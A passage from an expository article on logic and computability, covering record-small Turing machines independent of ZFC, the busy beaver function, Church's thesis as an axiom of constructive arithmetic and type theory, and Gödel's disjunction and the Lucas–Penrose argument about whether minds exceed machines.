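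The machine that searches ZFC for a contradiction can be written out explicitly. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) published a complete table for Z, a 7,910-state machine that ZFC cannot prove runs forever. Z uses one tape and two symbols, and starts on a blank tape.

Z searches for a counterexample to a statement of Friedman's about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. If the statement is true, ZFC is consistent, so using it avoided the need to program the axioms of ZFC. To save states, Z keeps most of its program as data on the tape, and a small group of states reads this data and carries it out. Z first has to write the data, using information stored in the "next state" column of its table. Each entry in that column can name any of thousands of states, whereas an entry in the "symbol written" column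 has only two possible values.

This design had a cost. The proof assumes that a set theory stronger than ZFC is consistent, and it relies on a result for which Friedman has published no proof. Aaronson, in *Three announcements*, reported that Stefan O'Rear had written a program that searches directly for contradictions in a system equivalent to ZFC, which would avoid the stronger assumption. O'Rear's machines were also much smaller. BusyBeaverWiki lists the later records, including these:

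| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
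| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The program Rocq has checked proofs for the last three. Much of the reduction in size comes from replacing ZFC with a simpler theory that is consistent exactly if ZFC is. Wade's machine leaves out the axiom of regularity, which rules out sets that are members of themselves. theHigherGeometer (2026) noted that the theory behind the 230-state machine appears to need only one template for generating axioms.

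If e is the 215-state machine, the model from the previous argument has a short description, consisting of a table of 430 lines and one extra instruction. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that this model is no more powerful than the Turing machine.

Whether a smaller machine sets a new record also depends on the theory it tests. In November, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported a 192-state machine, found with GPT-6 Astra, that halts if and only if a set theory called New Foundations is inconsistent. ZFC can prove New Foundations consistent, so it can prove that the machine runs forever, but Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers, cannot. By contrast, BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine for which we cannot prove whether it halts, even if we add to ZFC an axiom asserting that certain extremely large infinite sets exist.

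### The busy beaver function

These machines also put a limit on what ZFC can prove about the busy beaver function, which the Hungarian-American mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. BB(k) is the largest number of steps that any k-state machine takes before halting, among those that do halt when started on a blank tape with two symbols. For two states, the longest run belongs to this machine:

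| State | Symbol scanned | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blank | stroke | right | B |
| A | stroke | stroke | left | B |
| B | blank | stroke | left | A |
| B | stroke | stroke | right | stop |

It starts in state A, writes a stroke, moves right and writes another. It then goes back over the first stroke, writes two more to the left of it, and stops on its sixth step with four strokes on the tape. There are 20,736 possible tables with two states, and every other machine either stops within six steps or runs forever, so BB(2) = 6.

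No Turing machine can compute BB(k) for every k, because a k-state machine that is still running after BB(k) steps will never stop. Yedidia and Aaronson note that, for the same reason, BB eventually grows faster than every computable function, including Ackermann's.

Suppose that ZFC is consistent and proves that BB(215) is some particular number b. ZFC could also prove that the 215-state machine is still running after b steps, by checking those steps. ZFC would then prove that the machine never stops, and so that ZFC is consistent, which it cannot prove. The same argument works with an upper limit in place of the exact value, so ZFC cannot prove any specific upper limit on BB(215). Nor can it prove one on BB(k) for any larger k, since we can add states that the machine never uses. BB is a well-defined function, but Aaronson points out in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*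 that once we fix the axioms, only finitely many of its values are provable.

Conversely, an axiom stating the true value of BB(215) would be very powerful. BusyBeaverWiki credits Oscar Cunningham with observing that Peano arithmetic plus this axiom could prove the consistency of ZFC, although the proof would be far too long for anyone to write out.

The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025) announced the paper that proves BB(5) = 47,176,870. Rocq has checked the proof, and its methods also work in ZFC. The first value that ZFC cannot prove therefore lies in the range from BB(6) to BB(215). In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson conjectures that ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(20) and that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the value of BB(10).

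BB(6) was still unknown in November 2026. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower limit described by three towers of powers of ten. The first is eight tens high, the second has as many tens as the value of the first, and the third has as many as the value of the second. Finding BB(6) requires determining whether a six-state machine called Antihydra ever stops. Antihydra in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This seems very unlikely, but nobody has proved that it never happens, or shown that ZFC is too weak to prove it.

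## Church's thesis as an axiom of constructive arithmetic

Logicians have proved that a formula called "Church's thesis", usually written CT₀, is independent of Heyting arithmetic. Heyting arithmetic has the same axioms for the natural numbers as Peano arithmetic but uses constructive logic. The formula's name is misleading, because someone who hears of this result may conclude that nobody can ever prove or refute the Church–Turing thesis.

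### What "there is" promises

Every function f from the natural numbers to the natural numbers has a least value, since otherwise we could start from f(0) and keep finding smaller values forever. Communications of the ACM's *When Proofs Meet Programs* uses this argument as an example of a proof that shows something exists but not how to find it. Suppose f(n) is 0 if a particular Turing machine has stopped within n steps, and 1 if it is still running. The least value is 0 if the machine ever stops and 1 if it never does, but the proof doesn't show which.

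Constructive logic does not accept such proofs. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer began developing its ideas in 1907, and his student Arend Heyting later turned them into formal rules. *Intuitionistic Mathematics and Logic* (Moschovakis and Vafeiadou, 2020) gives the usual explanation of the logical words. A proof of "A or B" must prove a specific one of the two. A proof of "if A then B" is a method for turning any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that there is a number with some property must supply such a number.

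On this reading, "A or not A" is no longer a general law, because nobody has a method that proves or refutes every statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic*, Brouwer thought that accepting the law in general amounts to assuming that every mathematical problem has a solution. Constructive logic still proves, for each statement A, that "A or not A" cannot be false.

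Adding the law of excluded middle to Heyting arithmetic gives Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic proves everything that Heyting arithmetic proves. Gödel showed in 1933 that if either theory is consistent, so is the other.

### The formula

In constructive arithmetic, then, "for every x there is a y" promises a way of finding y from x. CT₀ adds that a Turing machine can find it:

∀x ∃y A(x, y) → ∃e ∀x ∃y ∃p (T(e, x, p) ∧ U(p, y) ∧ A(x, y))

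| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∀x ∃y A(x, y) | For every number x there is a number y that stands in the relation A to x |
| → | If the left side holds, so does the right side |
| ∃e ∀x | There is a number e, the same for every x |
| ∃y ∃p | For each x there are also numbers y and p |
| T(e, x, p) | p encodes the full record of a run in which machine e starts on x and stops |
| ∧ | And |
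| U(p, y) | y is the output at the end of that record |
| A(x, y) | y is one of the numbers we wanted |

Because e comes before x, a single machine must work for every input. If e came after x, the principle would be trivial, because for any number y, some machine prints y.

CT₀ gives one axiom for each relation A that the language of arithmetic can express. Many of these axioms are easy to prove. For example, let A(x, y) mean that y is greater than x and that y and y + 2 are both prime. If there is such a y for every x, a machine can find one by trying x + 1, x + 2 and so on. Heyting arithmetic can prove this implication without settling whether there are infinitely many twin primes. The same kind of search works for any relation that a machine can check.

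### Why Heyting arithmetic cannot prove it

Peano arithmetic refutes CT₀ for the following relation, which no machine can check. Let A(x, y) mean that y is 0 if machine x stops when given its own number, and 1 if it never does. Peano arithmetic proves that such a y exists for every x, because the machine either stops or does not. CT₀ would then provide a machine that finds y from x, and so solves the halting problem for machines that run on their own numbers. But Peano arithmetic can prove, using the self-defeating machine D, that no such machine exists.

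If Heyting arithmetic proved the same instance, Peano arithmetic would prove it too and would be inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, Heyting arithmetic does not prove CT₀.

The argument about D is constructive, so if we add CT₀ to Heyting arithmetic, we can prove that it is not the case that every machine either stops or never stops on its own number. In constructive logic, this means only that no method settles every case. It does not imply that some machine does neither, because we can still prove, for each machine, that this is impossible.

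### Why Heyting arithmetic cannot refute it

In 1945 Kleene published an interpretation of Heyting arithmetic, called realizability, that makes CT₀ true. It replaces the informal idea of a constructive proof with numbers. A number "realizes" a sentence if it encodes the information that a constructive proof of the sentence would have to contain.

| Sentence | What a realizer encodes |
|---|---|
| A true equation | Anything (every number realizes it) |
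| A and B | A realizer of A and a realizer of B |
| A or B | Either 0 and a realizer of A, or 1 and a realizer of B |
| If A then B | A Turing machine that turns every realizer of A into a realizer of B |
| For every x, A(x) | A Turing machine that turns each number n into a realizer of A(n) |
| There is an x such that A(x) | A number n and a realizer of A(n) |

A false equation has no realizer. "Not A" is short for "if A then 0 = 1", so it has a realizer exactly when A has none.

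Consider the sentence "for every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1", which means that every number is even or odd. To realize it, we can use the number of a machine that halves x and records the remainder. Given 7, the machine outputs (3, (1, 0)). Here 3 is the value of y, 1 selects the second equation, and the final 0 is arbitrary because any number realizes a true equation. Given 6, it outputs (3, (0, 0)).

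No number realizes "for every x, machine x either stops or never stops on its own number", because a realizer would be a machine that solves the halting problem. Rin and Walsh (2015) say in *Realizability Semantics for Quantified Modal Logic* that one of Kleene's original examples of a true sentence without a realizer concerned the halting problem.

Every theorem of Heyting arithmetic has a realizer. *Uniform Realizability Interpretations* (2026) derives this from a more general theorem. The usual proof finds a realizer for each axiom and checks that the rules of inference preserve realizability. For the axiom of induction, suppose that *a* realizes A(0), and *b* realizes "for every n, if A(n) then A(n + 1)". A single program can then compute a realizer of A(n) for any n by starting with *a* and using *b* to get realizers of A(1), A(2), and so on up to A(n).

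We can also find a realizer for CT₀. Suppose a realizes its left side, "for every x there is a y such that A(x, y)". Then a encodes a machine that turns each x into a number y and a realizer r of A(x, y). We modify this machine to output only y, and the number of the modified machine is the e that CT₀ requires. We get p by running machine e on x and recording the run, and we use r as the realizer of A(x, y). A Turing machine can carry out this conversion for any a, so the number of that machine realizes CT₀.

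Every theorem of Heyting arithmetic with CT₀ added therefore has a realizer. The formula 0 = 1 has none, so the combined theory is consistent, and Heyting arithmetic cannot refute any instance of CT₀.

This version of the argument uses ordinary mathematics, which assumes more than the consistency of Heyting arithmetic. But *Computability and analysis* (2012) points out that the language of arithmetic can express "e realizes A". David Nelson used this fact to carry out Kleene's argument within Heyting arithmetic, so a contradiction in the combined theory would yield one in Heyting arithmetic alone. Both halves of the independence proof therefore need only assume that Heyting arithmetic is consistent, or equivalently that Peano arithmetic is.

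Heyting arithmetic does satisfy a weaker form of the principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the Church–Kleene rule. Whenever it proves that for every x there is a y such that A(x, y), it also proves that some particular Turing machine finds such a y for each x. The rule applies only to theorems, whereas CT₀ also covers left sides that Heyting arithmetic cannot prove, such as the one about halting.

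### Why this is a different thesis

CT₀ does not express the Church–Turing thesis, because Peano arithmetic refutes CT₀ and nobody believes that it refutes the thesis. Peano arithmetic refutes CT₀ because in classical logic "there is a y" means only that y exists. On this reading, the halting function has a value for every machine, even if nobody can calculate all the values. Heyting arithmetic cannot settle CT₀ because it is compatible both with this reading and with Kleene's, under which y must come with a machine that finds it.

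Anne Troelstra showed that, in Heyting arithmetic, assuming a slightly more general form of CT₀ amounts to assuming that a sentence is true exactly when it has a realizer in Kleene's sense. Adopting this principle therefore means adopting an interpretation of the logical words. *Church's thesis and related axioms in Coq's type theory* (Forster, 2020) compares a version of the principle for functions to the axiom V = L. The principle restricts functions to those a program can compute, much as V = L restricts set theory to sets that can be built in a certain orderly way.

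Someone who already accepts the Church–Turing thesis could argue for CT₀ as follows. In constructive arithmetic, "for every x there is a y" means that there is an effective method for finding y from x. A Turing machine can carry out every effective method, so a Turing machine can find y. But this argument assumes the informal thesis, so it doesn't support that thesis.

Realizability gives no support either, because Kleene's definition already requires the methods to be Turing machines. If we let the machines in the table use a halting oracle, every theorem of Heyting arithmetic still has a realizer, but so does "every machine either stops or never stops", and CT₀ therefore fails. *Modified realizability subtoposes and total Weihrauch reducibility* (2026) reports that CT₀ also fails with most of the oracles it classes as computable. CT₀ fails in these cases because its left side requires only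 a y that a machine can find with the oracle's help, while its right side still requires an ordinary Turing machine.

Constructive mathematicians disagree about the principle. *From foundations to applications* (2026) compares three schools. The Russian school founded by Andrei Markov accepts it. The American mathematician Errett Bishop opposed identifying constructive mathematics with computable mathematics, but his mathematics is compatible with the principle. Brouwer's mathematics is incompatible with it because he also allowed sequences that someone produces by choosing one number after another, without following any rule.

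Church's thesis conflicts with Brouwer's fan theorem, which concerns trees of finite sequences of 0s and 1s. By the fan theorem, if every infinite sequence eventually leaves such a tree, there is a single length by which all of them have left. Kleene described a tree that contains arbitrarily long finite sequences but that every computable infinite sequence eventually leaves. If every infinite sequence were computable, all of them would leave Kleene's tree, and the fan theorem would limit the length of the finite sequences in it. This contradicts the fact that the tree contains arbitrarily long ones.

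### Theories for proof assistants

Proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Agda and Lean are programs that check mathematical proofs. They are based on type theories, in which proofs and programs are the same kind of object. In one of these, Martin-Löf type theory, Turing machines can compute every definable function on the natural numbers. Logicians wanted to know whether they could consistently add this fact to the theory as an axiom about all its functions.

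The consequences of adopting Church's thesis as an axiom depend on whether its "there is" is strong or weak. A strong "there is" provides a number that later constructions can use, while a weak one asserts only that a suitable number exists. With the strong kind, Church's thesis yields an operation that takes every function to the code of a program that computes it.

Such an operation conflicts with function extensionality, the principle that functions with the same values are equal. Equal functions would have to receive equal codes. For any machine, we can compare the code of the function that is 1 until the machine stops and 0 from then on with the code of the constant function 1. The codes would match exactly when the machine never stops. The theory would then have a function that solves the halting problem, which is impossible because the axiom makes all its functions computable.

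In 2018 Hajime Ishihara, Maria Emilia Maietti, Samuele Maschio and Thomas Streicher proved that the strong form of Church's thesis is consistent with a type theory called the Minimalist Foundation, even with the axiom of choice. *Inductive and Coinductive Topological Generation with Church's thesis* (2021) explains that the type theory's designers wanted a foundation for constructive mathematics that was compatible with both principles. In the 2018 interpretation, every function is the code of a program, so the operation that finds a function's code returns the function unchanged. In *A realizability semantics for inductive formal topologies* (2019), Maietti, Maschio and Rathjen extended the interpretation and formalised it in a constructive set theory.

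The 2018 result required giving up the ξ rule. Under this rule, the function that sends x to x + 0 equals the one that sends x to x, because x + 0 equals x. The rule fails in the interpretation because the two functions can have different codes. Pédrot (2024), in *Upon This Quote I Will Build My Church Thesis*, regarded the rule as indispensable and found a way to keep it.

Pédrot added three operations to Martin-Löf type theory. The first gives a function's code, the second gives the number of steps that code takes to run on an input, and the third gives a proof that the output is right. They do nothing until the function contains no unspecified variables. The first operation simplifies the function's definition as far as possible before encoding it, so a function that returns x + 0 receives the same code as one that returns x. Functions that agree on every input but simplify to different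 definitions can still have different codes, so extensionality still fails.

*Upon This Quote I Will Build My Church Thesis* proves that the enlarged theory is consistent and that its calculations always finish. Coq has checked the theorems, although Pédrot assumed that a suitable program-running function exists within the theory because constructing one in full would have been extremely laborious. Yamada's *Game semantics of Martin-Löf type theory, part III* (2020) had already offered a consistency proof by another method, but Pédrot still described the problem for the strong form as open.

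The weak form is easier to reconcile with type theory. Andrew Swan and Taichi Uemura proved in *On Church's Thesis in Cubical Assemblies* (2019) that it is consistent with univalent type theory, in which equivalent structures count as equal. Forster observes that refuting Church's thesis in Coq's theory needs both a classical axiom, which implies that every machine either stops or does not, and a choice axiom, which collects these facts into a function. Coq's theory proves neither axiom, so Forster suggests that Church's thesis may be consistent with either one alone.

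### When a value is knowable

Another formal version comes closer to what people can do. In the 1980s Stewart Shapiro and William Reinhardt independently introduced epistemic arithmetic, which adds to Peano arithmetic a symbol □, meaning "it is knowable that". Its logic is classical. Its axioms include the principles that whatever is knowable is true, and that if something is knowable, it is knowable that it is knowable. Rin and Walsh write its version of Church's thesis in this form:

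□∀x ∃y □A(x, y) → ∃e □∀x ∃y ∃p (T(e, x, p) ∧ U(p, y) ∧ □A(x, y))

The left side means that it is knowable that for every x there is a y for which A(x, y) is knowable. The right side means that there is a Turing machine that knowably finds such a y for every x. The halting function refutes CT₀ in Peano arithmetic but does not refute this principle, because the left side here requires the correct value to be knowable for every machine. The principle implies that it is not knowable that every halting question has a knowable answer.

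In 1985 Robert Flagg adapted realizability to prove that the principle is consistent with epistemic arithmetic. *The consistency of a variant of Church's Thesis* (Reinhardt, 1985) proved a similar result for an operator that stands for intuitive provability. Rin and Walsh later found that Flagg's construction, once repaired, supports a system with a slightly weaker rule for the universal quantifier than he had claimed. The consistency result does not depend on Flagg's construction alone, since *Two Proof-Theoretic Remarks on EA + ECT* (Halbach and Horsten, 2000) lists three proofs, each simpler than the one before.

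Epistemic arithmetic cannot prove the principle either, if Peano arithmetic is consistent. If we read □ as "it is true that", all the axioms hold, but the principle becomes CT₀, which Peano arithmetic refutes. The axioms therefore do not fix the meaning of "knowable", much as Heyting arithmetic does not fix the meaning of "there is".

This vagueness makes it hard to tell whether the formula captures the informal thesis. Horsten (1998), in *In Defense of Epistemic Arithmetic*, argues that some proposed formalisations are incorrect, and that no known result settles whether a refined version of Flagg's formalisation is adequate. *Human-Effective Computability* compares Shapiro's account of what people can compute with Kreisel and John Myhill's, and finds Shapiro's more stable under changes in what counts as knowable.

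The formula and the informal thesis each cover cases that the other does not. An effective method might always work without anyone being able to know that it does, and the formula would not apply to it. The left side of the formula could also hold even if people needed a new idea for each x, as in Kalmár's changing methods, but that would not count as an effective method. Someone who thinks people can keep having such ideas forever could therefore accept the Church–Turing thesis and reject the formula.

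## Whether human mathematical reasoning exceeds every Turing machine

The Church–Turing thesis concerns people who follow a method fixed in advance. A mathematician who is looking for a proof, or deciding whether to accept a new axiom, usually has no such method. The thesis could therefore be true even if mathematicians can prove things that no Turing machine can. Gödel's late remark about states of mind that grow without limit is best read as a remark about this kind of reasoning. However, the thesis would follow if one Turing machine could list every statement that people can establish, including the results of their calculations, because the machine could find any value that people can calculate by generating the list until the value appeared.

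### Gödel's disjunction

In *Some basic theorems on the foundations of mathematics and their philosophical implications*, a lecture at Brown University on 26 December 1951, Gödel argued that at least one of two claims must be true:

- No Turing machine lists exactly the mathematical statements that people can prove.
- There are questions of arithmetic that no human proof can ever settle.

Gödel called a question absolutely undecidable if no human proof can settle it. A stronger theory may settle a question that is independent of a weaker theory, but an absolutely undecidable question would stay open whatever axioms people came to recognise as true.

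To derive the disjunction, suppose that the first claim is false, so some machine lists exactly what people can prove. Since people accept the axioms of arithmetic and draw logical conclusions from them, the list behaves like a formal theory. We assume that people prove only truths, so the list is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the list does not include the statement that it is consistent, so people cannot prove this statement. They cannot refute it either, because it is true and they prove only truths. The statement is therefore absolutely undecidable, and the second claim holds. By Matiyasevich's later theorem, the undecidable question can be whether a particular polynomial equation has a whole-number solution.

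Both claims could be true. Gödel believed the first and rejected the second, but did not think he could prove either. He called only the disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

#### The idealised mathematician

The argument is about what people could prove in principle. Actual people will only prove finitely many statements, and some Turing machine can list them all. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, describes the idealised mind in this debate as one that makes no mistakes and knows every logical truth, although most logical truths have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. The debate also considers only this mind's mathematical results, not its creativity or feelings.

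In *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, Avron (2020) objects to the phrase "the human mind" because it suggests that all mathematicians would accept the same proofs. Almost all mathematicians from the Greeks to Gauss rejected proofs that treat an infinite collection as a completed whole, but Gödel used them freely.

Gödel thought that each claim counted against materialism. He reasoned that if no machine matches the mind, the mind cannot just be the brain, which seems to be a finite machine made of neurons. He also reasoned that if some questions are absolutely undecidable, people did not invent mathematics, because a creator knows everything about what he has created. Avron points out that the step from machines to brains relies on more than the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns algorithms. It also requires that no brain can produce uncomputable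 results, a form of the physical thesis. The physicist Roger Penrose accepts the first claim but rejects this step, and looks for uncomputable physical processes in the brain.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that the incompleteness theorems establish the first claim outright, and Penrose developed the argument in 1989. It has five steps:

1. Suppose that a Turing machine M lists exactly the arithmetical statements that a certain mathematician can prove.
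2. Gödel's method produces a statement G that is true if and only if M never lists G.
3. If M listed G, then G would be false. So if M lists only truths, it never lists G, and G is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning, and so can prove G.
5. The mathematician can therefore prove something that M never lists, which contradicts the supposition.

The mistake is in the fourth step. The reasoning proves only that G is true if everything M lists is true. To prove G, the mathematician would have to know that M lists only truths, or at least that its list is consistent. But M is a table of states and symbols, perhaps billions of lines long, and the mathematician could trust their own methods completely without recognizing that the table describes them. M can also prove that G is true if its list is consistent, so the mathematician has no advantage there.

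Consistency can be very hard to establish. Koellner's example is Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain search never finds a counterexample. If it were false, the search would find one, and this could be proved in Peano arithmetic, contradicting the extra axiom. The theory is therefore consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote in 2018, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody knew whether the theory was consistent.

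A defender could reply that an idealised mathematician would eventually settle every such question. But determining whether every theory is consistent is equivalent to solving the halting problem. Someone who assumes from the start that people can do this has already assumed that human reasoning exceeds every Turing machine.

The philosopher Stanisław Krajewski turned this objection into a theorem, which Cheng (2020) restates in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*. Suppose Lucas has a mechanical recipe which, given any machine with a consistent list, produces a statement that is not on that list. Some machine L lists everything the recipe produces. If L's list were consistent, the recipe would produce a statement for L that is not on L's list. But everything the recipe produces is on L's list, so the list must be inconsistent. Gödel's method, for instance, produces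 a false G for any inconsistent theory, because such a theory proves every statement, including its own G. Lucas would have to exclude inconsistent theories first, and no mechanical recipe can do that.

Lucas replied that he would answer whichever machine an opponent put forward, and was not offering a single method for all machines. According to Buechner, the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this does not help, because Lucas still could not prove G for a machine that was supposed to match a whole human mind. An opponent can also claim that some machine matches the mind but not specify which one.

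### Bringsjord's busy beaver argument

In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues argued that people can compute the busy beaver function, which no Turing machine can compute. Mathematicians have found its first few values. Bringsjord and colleagues add the premise that if people can find the value for n states, they can eventually find it for n + 1. It follows by induction that people can find every value.

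The main objection is that nothing supports this premise beyond the first few cases. A Turing machine can store all five values that anyone has found, so they are not evidence of any special power. ZFC, if it is consistent, cannot prove the value for 215 states, so people would need new axioms by that point at the latest, and more after that. Whether people can always recognise the right axioms is the point in dispute.

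### Knowing that one is a machine

In the 1980s, Reinhardt made the debate precise using epistemic arithmetic, interpreting its "knowable" symbol as "provable by an idealised human mind". Koellner writes this symbol as K and uses the name EAT for the system with an added truth predicate, which applies only to sentences that don't mention truth. In EAT, if the idealised mind can prove a statement, that statement is true, and the mind can prove this implication for each statement separately. Reinhardt showed that EAT proves Gödel's disjunction.

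He also distinguished three claims about minds and machines. In the table, Fₑ stands for the theorems of the eth formal theory, which a Turing machine can list, and "K = Fₑ" means that these theorems are exactly the arithmetical statements people can prove.

| Claim | Formula | Meaning | Consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Some machine matches the human mind | Yes (Reinhardt) |
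| Strong | K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | People can prove that some machine matches the human mind | Yes (Carlson) |
| Super-strong | ∃e K (K = Fₑ) | Some particular machine is one that people can prove matches the human mind | No (Reinhardt) |

Gödel had already seen why the super-strong claim fails. People can prove that they never prove 0 = 1. If they could also prove that machine e lists exactly what they can prove, they could conclude that machine e never lists 0 = 1, and therefore that its list is consistent. This conclusion would then be on the list, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

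The weak claim is consistent with EAT because we can describe a "mind" that satisfies all the axioms and is a machine. Suppose "people can prove A" means that EAT proves A and A is true. Whatever people can prove is then true by definition. They can prove whatever follows from things they can prove, because EAT's theorems and the truths are both closed under logical deduction. If they can prove A, they can also prove that they can prove A, because whenever EAT proves A, it also proves that people can prove A. All the axioms of EAT therefore hold, so all its theorems are true, and people in this sense can prove exactly the theorems of EAT, which a Turing machine can list.

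Therefore, no argument from the axioms of EAT can establish Gödel's first claim. Koellner thinks these axioms include everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assumed, and probably more than they needed.

For the strong claim, the same check becomes circular. People must be able to prove that some machine matches them, and we cannot confirm that this is true without first confirming that everything provable from it is true. Reinhardt conjectured that the strong claim was nevertheless consistent with EAT, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000, in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*. The last two rows differ because, under EAT, people might know that they are machines but could not know which machine they are.

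Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructed a machine that knows its own code but does not know that what it knows is true. This shows that, if people are machines, the obstacle to their knowing which machine they are depends on their knowledge of their own reliability.

### Penrose's second argument

Penrose published another argument in 1994, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found much more interesting than the first. In this one, the mathematician supposes that M lists exactly what he can prove, without needing to know beforehand that M is correct. On that supposition, M lists only truths, and so does M⁺, the theory formed by adding the supposition to M as an axiom. The Gödel statement for M⁺ is therefore true, and M⁺ cannot prove it. But the mathematician has derived it from the supposition, and M⁺ should be able to prove whatever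 he can derive from the supposition. Penrose concludes that the supposition is false.

The mathematician has to reason about the truth of everything he can prove, including statements about what he can prove, and this can lead to a contradiction. Consider the sentence "Nobody can prove this sentence". If somebody could prove it, it would be true, and so nobody could. Therefore nobody can prove it, but this reasoning is itself a proof of it. EAT avoids the contradiction because K attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, so a sentence cannot refer to its own provability in this way. Penrose's argument needs a more flexible notion of provability, and Stern shows in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument.

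Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tested Penrose's argument in a system called DTK, which extends a theory of truth by the logician Solomon Feferman. DTK has a predicate "determinate" for sentences that are definitely true or definitely false. Every sentence of arithmetic is determinate, but paradoxical sentences are not. In DTK, one can conclude that people can prove a sentence A only after proving both A and that A is determinate. Koellner showed that DTK proves Gödel's disjunction but that Penrose's argument is invalid in it. He also showed that, if DTK is correct about arithmetic, it can neither prove nor refute either of the two claims in the disjunction, even with stronger principles added about what people can prove.

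Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, defend the two steps that Koellner rejects, by restricting them to arithmetical formulas. They conclude that if a machine matches people in arithmetic, there must be some other determinate truth that people can know and the machine cannot derive. This does not contradict Koellner's result, which concerns arithmetic alone. Their conclusion also leaves open Gödel's first claim, that no machine can match everything people can prove about numbers.

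Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, add that even if mind and machine differ, the machine might prove arithmetical statements that people cannot. They argue that people could not know such a machine to be consistent. Their proof assumes that a consistent theory proves only true statements about numbers. Peano arithmetic with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is a counterexample, as in the case of ZFC. People who know that Peano arithmetic is consistent can know that the enlarged theory is consistent too, yet it proves a false statement, which they cannot prove. The conclusion holds if we replace "consistent" with "correct".

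#### A different theory of truth

Gödel hoped that a solution to the paradoxes would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine. *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?* (Stern, 2018) shows that there is such a proof in a theory of truth called KF. Suppose that a machine using classical logic lists exactly what people can prove, and that everything it lists is true. Let λ be the liar sentence, "λ is not true". Classical logic proves "λ or not λ", so the machine lists it, and it must be true. In KF, a true "or" sentence has a true part, but a contradiction follows whichever part is true, so there is no such machine.

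This vindicates Gödel's hope only weakly. The machine fails because it lists a sentence about λ that isn't true, not because people can prove something it cannot. Stern acknowledges that the argument would not apply to a machine that did not use classical logic. KF also cannot prove that its own conclusion is true.

### Whether the question has an answer

In a review of a 2016 book of essays on the disjunction, Raatikainen reports Koellner's suggestion that each of the two claims may be absolutely undecidable on some interpretations. Koellner also doubts that "provable by an idealised human mind" is a clear enough notion for the debate to make sense. If the claims are undecidable, there might be a fact about whether a machine matches the mind that nobody can ever prove, whereas if the notion is too unclear, there might be no such fact.

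Koellner's theorems do not establish absolute undecidability, because a claim that DTK cannot settle might follow from other principles people later accept, just as a statement independent of ZFC might follow from new axioms. Koellner gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help settle such claims, but this is a judgement about future theories rather than a theorem.

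Gödel expected the question to have an answer because he thought that people could go on finding the right new axioms. One way to do this is to add to a theory the statement that the theory is correct, do the same to the enlarged theory, and continue through infinitely many stages and beyond. In 1962 Feferman proved that this process reaches any given truth of arithmetic if the stages are described in a suitable way. But one has to recognise which descriptions are suitable, and this involves telling whether a computable ordering is a well-order, which is much harder than the halting problem. Wrigley (2022), in *Gödel's Disjunctive Argument*, argues that Gödel's position presupposes an ability of this kind, and that people have it if and only if no arithmetical question is absolutely undecidable. If so, nobody can use the ability as independent evidence for Gödel's view.

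The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that there is no principled point at which to stop idealising, so every mathematical truth is provable in principle. On that reading, the first claim is true and the second is false. But these idealised "people" would have so little in common with us that we could learn nothing about human minds from the answer.

Avron thinks that even the disjunction is not established. The purely mathematical part of it is that no formal theory proves exactly the truths of arithmetic. Any definite set of sentences therefore differs either from the set of truths or from every formal theory's set of theorems. This applies to people only if "what people can prove" is a definite set, and mathematics cannot show that it is.

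The disjunction can still hold if the notion of what people can prove is merely vague, because it is true for every way of making that notion precise that includes ordinary arithmetic, is closed under logic and contains only truths. Which of the two claims is true may depend on the choice. If people can prove exactly the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a machine matches them and some questions are absolutely undecidable. If they can prove every truth of arithmetic, no machine matches them and no arithmetical question is absolutely undecidable. If nothing about actual mathematicians favours either idealisation, the disjunction is true but there is no fact about which claim is true.
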